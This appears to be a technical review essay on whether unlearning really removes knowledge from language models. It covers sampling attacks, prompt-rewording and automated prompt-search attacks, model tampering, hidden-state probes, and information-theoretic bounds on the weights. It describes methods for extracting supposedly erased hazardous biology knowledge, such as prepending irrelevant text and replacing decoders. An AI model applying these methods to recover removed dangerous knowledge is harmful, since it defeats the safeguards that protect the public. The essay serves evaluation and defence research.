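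If each reply has a 2 per cent chance of containing the answer, 64 replies have a 73 per cent chance of containing it at least once. *Leak@k* suggests that answers surface because random sampling occasionally picks a first word-piece of the true answer that greedy decoding would never choose, and the model then completes the rest with high confidence. Consistent with this, top-p mattered more than temperature. When top-p was 0.2, which excludes unlikely word-pieces, extra samples revealed almost nothing more. A provider can fix top-p on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can change it.

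This result does not show that three quarters of the knowledge survived. *Leak@k* includes a control that the other experiment's results lack, a reference model retrained without the 20 authors. The retrained model's score still rose from 16.9 per cent with one sample to 56.5 per cent with 64, and its right answers must have come from clues in the questions and lucky guesses. In the same experiment, the NPO model's score rose from 20.6 to 69.2 per cent, so its lead over the retrained model grew from 3.7 to 12.7 percentage points. NPO seemed to have closed about two thirds of the gap between the original model and the retrained one when measured with one sample, but only a little over half with 64. That is still good evidence of incomplete unlearning, though much less dramatic than the raw score.

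Leak@k uses the true answer to pick the best reply, but an attacker who does not have the answer must also work out which of the 64 replies is right. This hardly matters for a password or a piece of code, which the attacker can try out. For an author's birthplace, the attacker may have to go with the most common reply, which may well be wrong.

*Leak@k* proposes a training method, RULE, that samples replies from the model during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. One version lowered leak@64 on TOFU to 2.9 per cent. The retrained model scored 56.5 per cent, so the RULE model avoids even the answers that a model without the knowledge would give by chance. The RULE model was also trained on the test questions, so its score doesn't show how it would respond to other wordings.

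### Searching for a better wording

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods, applied to models from three families, on WMDP biology questions that they had altered by hand. They turned the questions into poems or conversations, translated them, replaced the technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front.

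Average accuracy can mislead, as it does for one method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Across all the rewordings, ELM's accuracy averaged around 30 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it rose to 57.3 per cent when irrelevant Hindi text was placed before the question. The model scored 66.5 per cent before unlearning. For most of the other methods, including RMU, accuracy barely changed under any of the rewordings. Some of these methods had also damaged the model's general abilities, which may partly explain their resistance to rewording.

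*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. One language model rewrites a question many times, the unlearned model replies, and a scoring step rates how much each reply reveals. The first model then rewrites the most successful versions again, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. The attack doesn't need access to the weights, but on multiple-choice questions it uses the probabilities that the unlearned model gives to the four options.

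The table shows the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded, for NPO and for SimNPO, a simplified variant.

| Benchmark and method | Original question | 1,000 samples | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| TOFU, SimNPO | 2 | 45.25 | 60 |
| WMDP biology, NPO | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| WMDP biology, SimNPO | 22 | 26 | 33 |

NPO and SimNPO look similar on the original questions, but under the search, SimNPO does much worse than NPO on TOFU and much better on WMDP. A developer choosing between them could not have predicted this from ordinary test scores.

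These percentages are not a reliable estimate of a real attacker's success rate, because the rewriting model is given the true answer. Its instructions forbid it to put the answer in the prompt, but in one published example the successful prompt names the city where an author grew up, which is the answer, and the search still counts the reply as a leak. In another, the answer is the Star Wars genre, and the reworded prompt asks which "universe" the author writes about. On multiple-choice questions, the search stops as soon as the right letter becomes the most likely answer, which some rewording might achieve even in a model without the relevant knowledge. Rybak and colleagues did not run the search on a model that had never been trained on the material, so it is unknown how much of the success is extraction. The comparison with repeated sampling is also uneven, at 4,220 attempts against 1,000.

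In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) guarded against this problem by using universal attacks. Each attack had to work on any question, so it could not contain the answer to a particular one. They applied eight unlearning methods separately to a Llama model with eight billion parameters, then tested five prompt-based attacks on each resulting model. The original model scored 70 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. The best attack raised accuracy from 24 to 38 per cent for ELM and from 26 to 34 per cent for RMU, but by only one or two points for five of the other methods.

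### Why more testing does not produce an upper limit

Che and colleagues argue that those small gains can only be a lower bound on the worst case. If the best known prompt gets 34 per cent, the worst case is at least 34 per cent, and it could be 70 even if every other attack tried so far has failed. A certificate needs an upper bound, and testing alone can provide one only if the testers try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts that are just 20 word-pieces long.

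Failed searches still provide some evidence. If skilled testers with plenty of time and full access to the model find nothing, a less capable attacker will probably find nothing either. Che and colleagues suggest making the test harsher than the expected attack by also tampering with the weights. Tampering did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of their 65 models, and at least as well as separate attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. It is therefore a useful warning sign, but the five exceptions show that it doesn't give a proven upper bound on what other attacks can achieve.

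### Knowledge that the attacker brings

Even a proved worst-case bound on the model's own knowledge does not limit what a user can put into the prompt. If a user pastes in an encyclopedia article on the WHO, a model whose weights contain nothing about its founding can answer "1948" without breaching any bound. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two contributions:

I(Y; documents, reply) = I(Y; documents) + I(Y; reply | documents).

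The first term on the right measures how much the user's documents already reveal about the answer Y, and the second measures how much the reply adds for someone who has those documents. An output bound can limit only the second term, which is zero in this example.

A bound calculated for a user who starts with nothing may not hold for a user who already has related information. For example, neither a scrambled secret nor the random string used to scramble it reveals anything about the secret on its own, but anyone with both can recover it. The user may have one in a document, and the model's reply may supply the other. A worst-case bound therefore has to cover what attackers may already have, as well as every prompt they may send.

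Mutual information also does not measure the effort needed to derive an answer. If the answer follows from 3,000 pages of technical papers, the papers in principle already contain all the information, and a reply that explains it adds zero bits. Yet that reply may be decisive for a user who could not have understood the papers. The same is true when the model finds the papers through web search, even if its weights hold nothing on the subject.

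## Does silence at the output show that the knowledge is gone?

A model can store a fact in full and never reveal it in any answer. The data processing inequality allows this because it only limits how much information the outputs carry, given how much the weights carry. If the weights carry at most 0.1 bits about an answer, the outputs also carry at most 0.1 bits. But the weights may carry the whole answer even when the outputs are proven to reveal nothing about it.

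### A decoder that ignores the answer

A model with only two numbers in its hidden state is enough to prove this. Suppose again that a coin toss decides whether the training text dates the founding of the WHO to 1948 or 1949. When someone asks for the year, the hidden state is (a, s). The first number, a, depends only on the wording of the question. The second, s, is +1 if the coin chose 1948 and −1 if it chose 1949. The decoder gives each year a score:

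score of 1948 = 2a + 0 × s

score of 1949 = a + 0 × s

The model turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Because the decoder multiplies s by zero, the probabilities are the same whichever way the coin fell. This holds for any wording and any number of samples, so the outputs carry exactly zero bits about the year.

Someone who has the weights can replace the decoder:

score of 1948 = 10 × s

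score of 1949 = −10 × s

The model now gives the right year, with about two errors in a billion answers. The new decoder is the same for both outcomes of the toss, so it cannot have supplied the year, which must have been in the hidden state all along. In a real network, the attacker would first have to use a probe to find where and how the year is stored.

The probabilities would also stay the same if s added 5 to both scores instead of 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

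Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a general version. They start from a reference model with a linear decoder and shift the hidden state of every forget-set input by a fixed vector that the decoder maps to zero. The outputs stay identical to the reference model's, but a linear probe can detect the shift. Image classifiers have many such vectors. For example, ResNet-18 feeds 512 numbers into its decoder, which produces ten scores on CIFAR-10, so at least 502 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on the output.

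Language models usually have more tokens in their vocabulary than hidden dimensions (32,000 against 4,096 in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2). A decoder of that shape typically maps no direction to exactly zero, though it can map some directions close to zero.

The weights can also depend on the forget set in ways unrelated to a blind decoder. Training can reach many equivalent settings of the weights, and Golatkar and colleagues point out that the forget set may influence which one it reaches. An attacker who can read the weights could exploit that difference even though it never affects the model's answers.

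### A theorem about approximate blind spots

The main theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues deals with decoders that almost ignore a direction. They call a direction v in the hidden state ε-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes every word-piece's score by the same amount, give or take ε. Suppose a secret S affects the hidden state's position along v. Let μ_S be the average position for a given secret, and τ² the variance of the noise around that average. The theorem has two parts, both in nats:

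I(S; hidden state) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

I(S; next word-piece | context) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here Var is the variance and N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when the quantity is Gaussian. If μ_S is Gaussian with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.01, and ε is 0.01, then the hidden state carries at least 3.3 bits about the secret, while the next word-piece carries at most 0.00014 bits.

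To prove the lower bound, Reisizadeh and colleagues look only at the position along v, which is the secret's contribution plus noise. The standard entropy power inequality then limits how much information about the secret the noise can hide. For the upper bound, they compare the scores under two different secrets. Apart from a shift common to all the scores, these differ by at most ε times the distance between the two positions. The KL divergence between the resulting word distributions is at most half the square of that difference, and averaging over pairs of secrets gives the variance.

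The proof's steps are valid, but its assumptions do not fit the model the theorem is meant to describe. In the paper's set-up, the weights are fixed and the hidden state is a fixed function of the context. The context therefore determines the next-token scores, and only the random draw of the token remains, which is independent of the secret S. So the information in the upper bound, I(S; next token | context), is zero for every decoder, including that of a model that recites the forget set word for word.

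The theorem also assumes noise that is independent of both the context and the secret. A hidden state that the context fully determines has no such noise. Separately, the lower bound is zero for any secret with a finite list of possible values, such as a year that must be either 1948 or 1949, because such a secret has zero entropy power. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat the secret as a point in a continuous space of meanings, which is convenient mathematically but fits dates and names less well.

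The result can be repaired by removing the conditioning on context from the upper bound and requiring the noise to be independent only of the secret. Differences between prompts can then provide the noise, and both proofs hold. For a secret with two values, a direct calculation can replace the lower bound. If the two values put the hidden state at +1 and −1 along v, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sign of the hidden state along v reveals the secret almost every time. The hidden state therefore carries almost the full bit, while the next word-piece still carries at most 0.00014 bits.

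The repaired theorem shows that a model can retain all of the knowledge even when its outputs reveal almost none of it. Experiments are needed to determine whether any unlearning method produces such a model.

### Giving the model a new decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues replaced the decoder in real models, as in the toy example. For each layer of each unlearned model, they trained a new decoder on 80 per cent of the forget set's questions and answers, then tested whether it could answer the other 20 per cent from that layer's hidden states. These decoders write out their answers, whereas earlier probes of unlearned models mostly picked from a few options.

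The researchers tested a one-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MUSE's news articles, and Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, which they rewrote as open questions. On TOFU, the hidden states of almost every unlearned model leaked more than its answers did. On the news articles, the models scored close to zero when asked to continue a passage word for word, but the probes recovered significant amounts of text at several layers.

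The biology results were similar. Another language model graded the answers and scored models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or SimNPO near zero, yet the probes extracted substantial hazardous content from the same models. RMU did best on the original multiple-choice questions, lowering accuracy to 31 per cent, compared with about 42 for NPO and SimNPO, but it leaked considerably more than they did under the new probes.

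In one published example, a model was asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answers 2004, but a probe on its layer 28 gives the correct answer, 2005. However, the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so a model that had never seen the BBC article might also have given that year. Running the same probes on a reference model would show how often this happens, but the paper describes no such test.

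Other work suggests that unlearning acts mainly on the last stages of the network. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares hidden states before and after unlearning and finds that they point in nearly the same direction for the first two-thirds of the layers. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a small change to a long vector could remove the part that held the answer. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports more direct evidence. For many unlearning methods, linear probes recovered close to the original accuracy on the deleted data, and adjusting only the final classifier was enough to make a model appear to have forgotten.

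### Training against the probe

If probes can find what unlearning leaves behind, a developer can use them during training. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which trains decoders on four middle or late layers to predict the forget-set text while training the model to make those decoders fail. PARS keeps the usual NPO and retain-set objectives, and training took about two hours longer than plain NPO on each benchmark.

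The table gives scores on the MUSE news articles before and after a relearning attack of 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set. SAM is a variant of NPO designed to resist such attacks. Before any unlearning, the model scored 56.3 for word-for-word recall and 63.7 for answering questions about the articles.

| Method | Recall, before attack | Recall, after attack | Questions, before attack | Questions, after attack |
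|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

The three methods score almost the same before the attack, so the output scores did not show that PARS would hold up better. After the attack, PARS scores about 35 per cent lower than SAM on recall and 10 per cent lower on questions. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61 and 19 per cent, but its table does not support those figures.

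On TOFU the advantage disappeared. PARS cut the entailment score to 13.0 per cent, against 18.6 for NPO, but after the attack both scored 20.4. The paper describes the 13.0 as perfect forgetting, which may be fair, since the reference model in the *Leak@k* experiment scored 16.9 through clues and lucky guesses alone. But PARS still scored 73.7 per cent on leak@64, barely below NPO's 75.9. Suppressing what a probe can read seems to help against relearning attacks in some settings, but it is far from guaranteeing protection.

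### An audit in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure how much unlearning leaves behind. They recorded a model's hidden states before and after unlearning, and estimated how much each set reveals about a yes-or-no label: whether a given text belongs to the forget set. The information in the original model has two parts:

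I(label; original hidden states) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Unlearned knowledge is present only in the original model's hidden states, while residual knowledge is present in both models' hidden states. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues trained one simple probe on each model and forced the two probes to make the same predictions. The more accurate those shared predictions, the more information the two models have in common.

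For an eight-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU, the residual was 0.41 bits after plain reversed training, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. In a reference model it was 0.002 bits, which makes it much less likely that the probes merely learned the label from the wording of the texts.

The individual figures are less reliable than they look. All the methods started from the same original model, so unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for every method. In the published table, the totals for Llama range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and that 0.26-bit difference is as large as the entire residual reported for NPO.

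The label also covers only membership in the forget set. A model that refused every question about the deleted authors and answered all others would reveal the label perfectly without revealing any author's birthplace. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied this membership and not particular sensitive facts.

A residual close to zero can't certify unlearning, as they suggest it could, because their estimate is a lower bound that includes only what simple probes find. A low value may just mean that the probes were too weak. A high value is good evidence that unlearning is incomplete, so the measure has some use as a warning sign. Across three model families, its correlation with the success of fine-tuning attacks was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

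RMU left the least knowledge behind in Goel and colleagues' audit, but it leaked more than the other methods on the biology questions in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different benchmarks and different probes. Goel and colleagues trained yes-or-no classifiers on the final layer, while Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders that write text from every layer. A developer who relied on only one of these results could pick the wrong method.

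### Networks small enough to read

Nobody knows exactly how a large model's weights store a fact, so researchers have to infer what remains after unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks small enough to inspect directly. One network has 16 inputs, each on or off, in four groups of four. It has to answer yes when every input in at least one group is on. Each group, called a clause, stands in for a piece of knowledge, and its pattern is visible in the network's first-layer weights.

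Kodama and colleagues made the networks unlearn a clause, but its pattern was still visible in the weights. They tuned each unlearning method so that the network stopped recognising that clause but still recognised the others. They then measured how far the weights for the deleted clause had turned, on a scale where 0 means the same direction as before and 1 means an unrelated one. The result was at most 0.002 after reversed training and at most 0.017 after the task-vector method, which subtracts the weight changes that extra training on the clause would produce.

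Next they fine-tuned the networks on only the remaining clauses, which shared no inputs with the deleted one. Within 60 rounds, 83 per cent of the task-vector networks and 46 per cent of the reverse-trained ones again recognised at least four in five examples of the deleted clause. In the task-vector networks, the weights moved back almost exactly along the line on which unlearning had moved them.

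The results differed for a third method, distillation, which trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on permitted data. The new network's weights for the deleted clause were unrelated to the original ones, and fine-tuning on the other clauses never brought the clause back. But fine-tuning on all the clauses, including the deleted one, also failed to restore it within 60 rounds. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new weights do not easily accommodate another clause, so the distilled networks are weak evidence about what the fine-tuning data could teach. The task-vector networks are better evidence of extraction, because their weights moved back towards the old pattern although the fine-tuning data contained no examples of the deleted clause.

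These experiments show that a method can meet the usual target (no response to the deleted item, normal performance elsewhere) while hardly changing the weights that store that item. They cannot show how often this happens in real language models, which are far more tangled. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that language models also regain deleted behaviour after minimal fine-tuning.

### What a probe may have learned for itself

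A probe is also a trained model, so its right answers may come from its own training data rather than from the unlearned model. The new decoders that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained for Llama 2 have about 131 million weights each, which is plenty for learning patterns in that data. A decoder trained on hundreds of short factual answers learns to reply in the expected format, such as a year or a name, and some of those replies will be right by chance. The unlearned model may have scored lower only because it no longer replied in that format.

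Related facts are a bigger problem. If the 80/20 split on TOFU was made by question, the decoder was trained on about 16 of each author's 20 questions and tested on the other four. A decoder that has learned that an author was born in Seoul and writes in Korean can make a good guess at the author's nationality, whatever the hidden states contain.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for signs that a language model had memorised a text, such as a standard software licence. A probe trained to tell one memorised text from one paraphrase was right every time in every model, but only because it relied on the wording. They therefore trained probes on several pairs of texts and tested them on a pair left out of training.

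Even then, much of the apparent signal did not come from memorisation. When neither text in a pair was memorised, the probe could still tell the two kinds of text apart about 80 per cent of the time in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. After Rupa and Andy subtracted this baseline, the average excess was 32 percentage points for Pythia-70M, a small pretrained model, and 19 for an untrained copy of the same network with random weights.

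A reference model gives the fairest baseline, because it has learned everything except the forget set. Yong and colleagues used one to test image classifiers that had unlearned one class. The classifiers' accuracy on that class had dropped to about zero, yet linear probes still recognised 70 to 83 per cent of its images. On a reference model, the probe recognised 45.1 per cent. General visual features and the probe's training therefore account for more than half of the 70 to 83 per cent, and only the remaining 25 to 38 percentage points are evidence that knowledge of the class survived unlearning.

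Another option is to keep the deleted material out of the probe's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses artificial languages built from known rules, some of which the model then has to forget. The probe is trained only on text that follows the kept rules, then tested on text that uses a deleted rule. Because the probe cannot have learned the deleted rule from its training data, success is strong evidence that the model still represents that rule. However, this method is more likely to miss retained knowledge, because the probe succeeds only if the model represents deleted and kept rules in the same way.

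### Why a failed probe proves little

By the data processing inequality, a probe's answers cannot carry more information than the hidden states it reads. A probe's success therefore gives a lower limit on the information in those states, after correcting for the probe's own contribution, but its failure gives no upper limit.

Suppose a hidden state stores a yes-or-no answer in two coordinates, each either +1 or −1. The answer is yes if they match and no if they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives each coordinate a weight and adds up the results. With enough training data, it predicts a 50 per cent chance of yes in every case, because neither coordinate alone helps predict the answer. Multiplying the two coordinates gives the answer every time.

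Rupa and Andy found a comparable effect in Pythia-70M. They trained the model so that a linear probe using averages over all the words of a text could no longer separate memorised texts from paraphrases. At one middle layer, a newly trained linear probe fell to 55 per cent, about chance. The best non-linear classifier they tried still reached 79 per cent at that layer, and the deepest layer remained readable at 93 per cent.

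A very low score can be just as misleading. After a simpler version of the same training, a new probe on the deepest layer got every unseen text wrong. Reversing its answers would make it right every time, so an auditor could be wrong to conclude from an accuracy of zero that nothing was left. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the result from shuffled labels.

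Training a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge does not guarantee that the knowledge is removed either. In one experiment, a small network that had memorised several secrets was trained to behave like one that never had. It almost completely stopped reciting the secrets, but a probe for memorisation still scored 92 per cent on it, compared with 66 per cent on the network it was imitating. Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks, by contrast, started from random weights, so they had no previously stored knowledge to preserve.

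Even if every possible probe failed on every hidden state an auditor collected, the weights could still hold the answer, because another prompt may activate parts of the network that the auditor's prompts did not. Fine-tuning can also change how the network computes its hidden states, and probing the frozen model cannot rule this out.

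## What would a bound on the weights rule out?

A probe can miss knowledge that another prompt or some fine-tuning would bring out, but prompts and fine-tuning both start from the same weights. Deeb and Roger therefore define removal at the level of the weights. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The procedure has removed the answer if and only if

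I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

In the WHO example, the weights from 1948 runs must therefore follow the same distribution as those from 1949 runs. Even someone who had studied a million labelled examples of each could only guess which kind of run produced a new set of weights.

### Why no attack can get round it

An attacker has three things to work with: the unlearned weights W, some data of their own D, and chance, such as the random seed of a fine-tuning run. A jailbreak, a trained probe and a week of fine-tuning are all ways of computing a result A from these three. If the chance element is independent of everything else, the data processing inequality gives

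I(Y; A | D) ≤ I(Y; W | D).

No attack can extract more information about the answer from the model than the weights add to the attacker's data. Unlike an output bound, this limit needs no cap on the number of queries, and it still applies after the attacker changes the model.

The condition "given D" matters, and Deeb and Roger's formula leaves it out. Suppose a second coin decides whether the training text dates another organisation to 1950 or 1951, and unlearning leaves only a record of whether the two coins matched. The weights then carry zero bits about either year alone, so both facts count as removed. But an attacker who looks up the second date can work out the first. Making the facts independent doesn't prevent this, since the two coins are already independent.

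A bound on the whole forget set F closes this gap. If the attacker's data D and the answer Y are both parts of F, the chain rule gives

I(Y; W | D) ≤ I(F; W).

A weight bound should therefore cover the forget set as a whole, because a separate bound for each fact allows combinations like this one.

None of this limits relearning. If the attacker's data give the year, they already determine Y, so both sides of the first inequality are zero no matter how quickly the model learns the answer.

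For extraction, though, the definition may be stricter than safety requires. Suppose the weights contained a long document encrypted with a 128-bit key that the developer had destroyed. Only one key would turn it into sensible text, so nearly all the information would still be there, but nobody could read it in practice. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound has this drawback, since it allows for an attacker who could simulate every possible training run. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach could be enough, but note that developers have overestimated how well their models resist jailbreaks.

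### What is the alternative to a skill?

The definition requires an alternative answer that training could have supplied. A date has one, because the text could have said 1949 while everything else stayed the same. The alternative to an ability, such as debugging a program or planning an experiment, is much less clear. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a capability their method does not cover.

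One way around this is to vary the training data instead of the answer. If we draw 100 chemistry exam papers at random from a large pool and keep them out of training, the weights will carry zero bits about which papers we drew. But the model may still pass all 100 exams because it learned chemistry from textbooks. Rosati and colleagues make the same point about filtering dangerous data, noting that this kind of mutual information measures dependence on a particular sample and that harmless data can support the same task.

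The bound by Golatkar and colleagues also covers only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set. In their example, the data are photographs of faces. Anyone can infer that the forgotten photographs probably showed two eyes, and no unlearning method could or should prevent that.

For a capability that mixes facts and skills, a bound on the weights could still cover the arbitrary details, such as the exact settings that made a laboratory procedure work. The protection this gives depends on how easily an attacker could look up those details or find them by trial and error.

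### A bound that can be calculated

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* calculates a bound on the weights the same way as the later output bound, by comparing the unlearned model with a reference model. The developer first applies a scrubbing function S, which can shift the weights and add noise. The attacker then applies a readout function f, which might return a reply to a prompt or the number of steps that fine-tuning takes to succeed.

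The developer applies a second function, S₀, which can be called the certificate map, to the reference model. S₀ must not depend on the forget set. Otherwise, S could leave the weights unchanged while S₀ replaced the reference model with a new one trained on all the data. The two distributions would then match perfectly even though the model had forgotten nothing.

With that restriction, for any readout function f,

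I(Y; f(scrubbed weights)) ≤ average of KL(scrubbed weights ‖ reference weights after S₀).

A developer could bring the right-hand side to zero by setting every weight to zero, which would also destroy the model. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum that they call the forgetting Lagrangian:

error on the retain set + λ × KL(scrubbed weights ‖ reference weights after S₀).

A larger λ favours forgetting over accuracy. If S shifts the weights to h(w), and both functions add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the divergence is at most the average over random seeds of

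½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′),

where w′ are the reference weights trained from the same seed. For a single weight, this is the squared gap divided by twice the noise variance. A gap of 0.3 gives 0.09 / 0.02 = 4.5 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 nats when it is 0.3.

For example, suppose the result of a coin toss in the forget set moves the weight 0.3 above or below its reference value. An attacker sees the noisy weight and guesses the result.

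| Noise (standard deviation) | Bound (nats) | Highest accuracy the bound allows | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 95% | 84% |
| 2.1 | 0.01 | 57% | 56% |

The first bound rules out nothing, because a fair coin toss contains only 0.69 nats. The noise has to be about seven times the gap to bring the attacker close to random guessing.

Noise on that scale is costly. Near the weight's best value, the model's error on the retain set rises roughly as a quadratic with some curvature B, so noise with standard deviation σ adds Bσ²/2 to the average error. The bound for a gap g is g²/(2σ²). Multiplying the two gives

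Bg²/4,

however much noise the developer chooses. A bound nine times smaller therefore does nine times as much damage. The only ways to improve the bargain are to reduce the gap first or to put the noise into weights that matter little to the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues' method is designed to do both.

If the error is quadratic, one step of Newton's method reaches the reference weight and removes the gap completely. The slope at the current weight equals B times its distance from the retain set's best value, so dividing the slope by B gives the distance to move. Golatkar and colleagues prove a version for many weights, including for training that stops early. On a small logistic regression problem, which is not quadratic, their procedure still left less than 1 nat.

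### Thousands of nats in small image networks

Deep networks were much harder because the full curvature matrix was too large and a simplified version was too inaccurate for the Newton step. Golatkar and colleagues therefore skipped that step and only added noise to the weights. One variant sets the noise using the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. The table gives its results for networks that had to forget either 100 images from one class or the whole class. The faces come from Lacuna-10 and the photographs from CIFAR-10.

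| Network and forgotten data | Bound (nats) | Test error, reference | Test error, scrubbed | Error on forgotten images, reference | Error on forgotten images, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, 100 faces | 3,300 | 10.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-18, 100 faces | 2,600 | 18.2% | 24.5% | 29.0% | 17.7% |
| All-CNN, 100 photographs | 33,400 | 14.6% | 19.8% | 19.3% | 23.3% |
| All-CNN, a class of photographs | 458,100 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 100% | 100% |

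Even the smallest of these bounds, 2,600 nats, allows more than 37 bits for each of the 100 forgotten images. Recording whether an image was in the training set takes at most one bit, so the bound cannot rule out that the weights contain this information for every image.

A bound can be loose, and the networks may have leaked far less than it allows. But on faces, both scrubbed networks recognised the forgotten images better than a network trained without them, despite doing worse on the test set, so some information about those images had probably survived. The scrubbed networks took longer to relearn the forgotten data than networks treated with simpler methods, which suggests that the noise had removed some information.

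The bounds are also estimates. The theory averages over random seeds, but the experiments used a single seed, according to the paper's appendix. The calculation also depends on pretraining, because two networks that start from the same pretrained weights stay closer together during fine-tuning. But the bound then doesn't cover anything the network learned in pretraining.

### Could a developer get such a bound for a language model?

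That last restriction is serious for language models because their dangerous knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. Producing a reference model would require repeating pretraining without the forget set, and even with the same random seed, the two runs could end with very different weights after so many steps.

Small differences also add up. In a model with a billion weights, a gap of just one thousandth of the noise's standard deviation in each weight gives a bound of

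½ × (0.001)² × 10⁹ = 500 nats,

or about 720 bits. More noise would lower this figure at the expense of accuracy. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar and colleagues found that the noise in their earlier method wiped out much of what the network should have retained, because the original weights were so far from the reference weights.

A Newton step can't be relied on to close the gap either. A network with more weights than training examples has many settings that fit the retain set equally well. The curvature is zero along the directions that connect them, so the matrix has no inverse and doesn't determine where retraining would end up. The later method avoids this by treating the network as approximately linear around its pretrained weights, which again assumes that the forget set was used only in fine-tuning.

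The developer also needs more than the model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* illustrates this with a learner that returns the smallest positive example in its data. One dataset contains positive examples at 1 and 2, another at 1 and 10, and both produce the answer 1. After the example at 1 is deleted, the right answers are 2 and 10. A method given only the model and the deleted example has the same input in both cases, so it cannot be right each time. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to these reference answers, the method's output must diverge from at least one of them by 8 nats or more. For a standard linear classifier, the paper proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed amount of noise gives a finite guarantee for every dataset.

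Existing information measures for language models, such as those of Xu and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, cover only outputs or hidden states.

### One trained model is one sample

A developer would also struggle to measure the information directly instead of using formulas, because mutual information is defined over a distribution of training runs and the developer has only one run.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a single set of weights proves little about which data produced it. Training proceeds in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. For standard image models, the team could replace batches containing the data to be forgotten with other batches that produced almost the same step, so the same weights, to within a small error, could have arisen with or without those data. They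 conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm, and that a developer can at most prove to an auditor which algorithm it ran.

That conclusion applies better to requests to delete personal data than to dangerous knowledge. If the weights yield a working recipe for a weapon, it hardly matters that another dataset could have produced them. But that possibility does mean that inspecting the released file cannot establish the kind of bound Deeb and Roger's definition requires.

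Suppose, then, that a very rich developer repeats the whole process many times, with randomly varied facts, and estimates the information from the results. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on what this could show. Consider any method that reports a lower limit on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the underlying distribution. With at least 50 samples, there is a 96 per cent chance or better that it reports no more than

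2 ln N + 5 nats.

The proof replaces the true distribution with a simpler one that keeps the common outcomes but replaces all the rare ones with roughly N² possibilities. A sample of size N will seldom contain the same rare outcome twice, so samples from the two distributions look alike. But the simpler distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. The method must be correct for the simpler distribution, so it must give a small number for both.

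A thousand complete training runs could thus demonstrate at most 19 nats, or 27 bits. Demonstrating 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ runs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the amount of information.

The theorem covers only methods that assume nothing about the distribution, so an experimenter can avoid this limit by planting facts drawn from a known distribution. For example, if an experimenter puts a random 1,000-digit number into the training data and then recovers it from the weights, that single run shows that the weights hold the whole number.

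A certificate has to show that information is absent, but recovering a planted number shows only that it is present. McAllester and Stratos's theorem is about lower limits, but upper limits are no easier to establish. Suppose each run uses a fresh coin toss, and unlearning works perfectly. The developer ends up with N different sets of weights, each paired with an unrelated heads or tails. Now suppose instead that some patternless rule assigns heads or tails to every possible set of weights, so that the weights determine the toss. The developer's records would look the same. A method that assumes nothing about the distribution must allow for the second case, so it has to report almost a full bit in the first case too.

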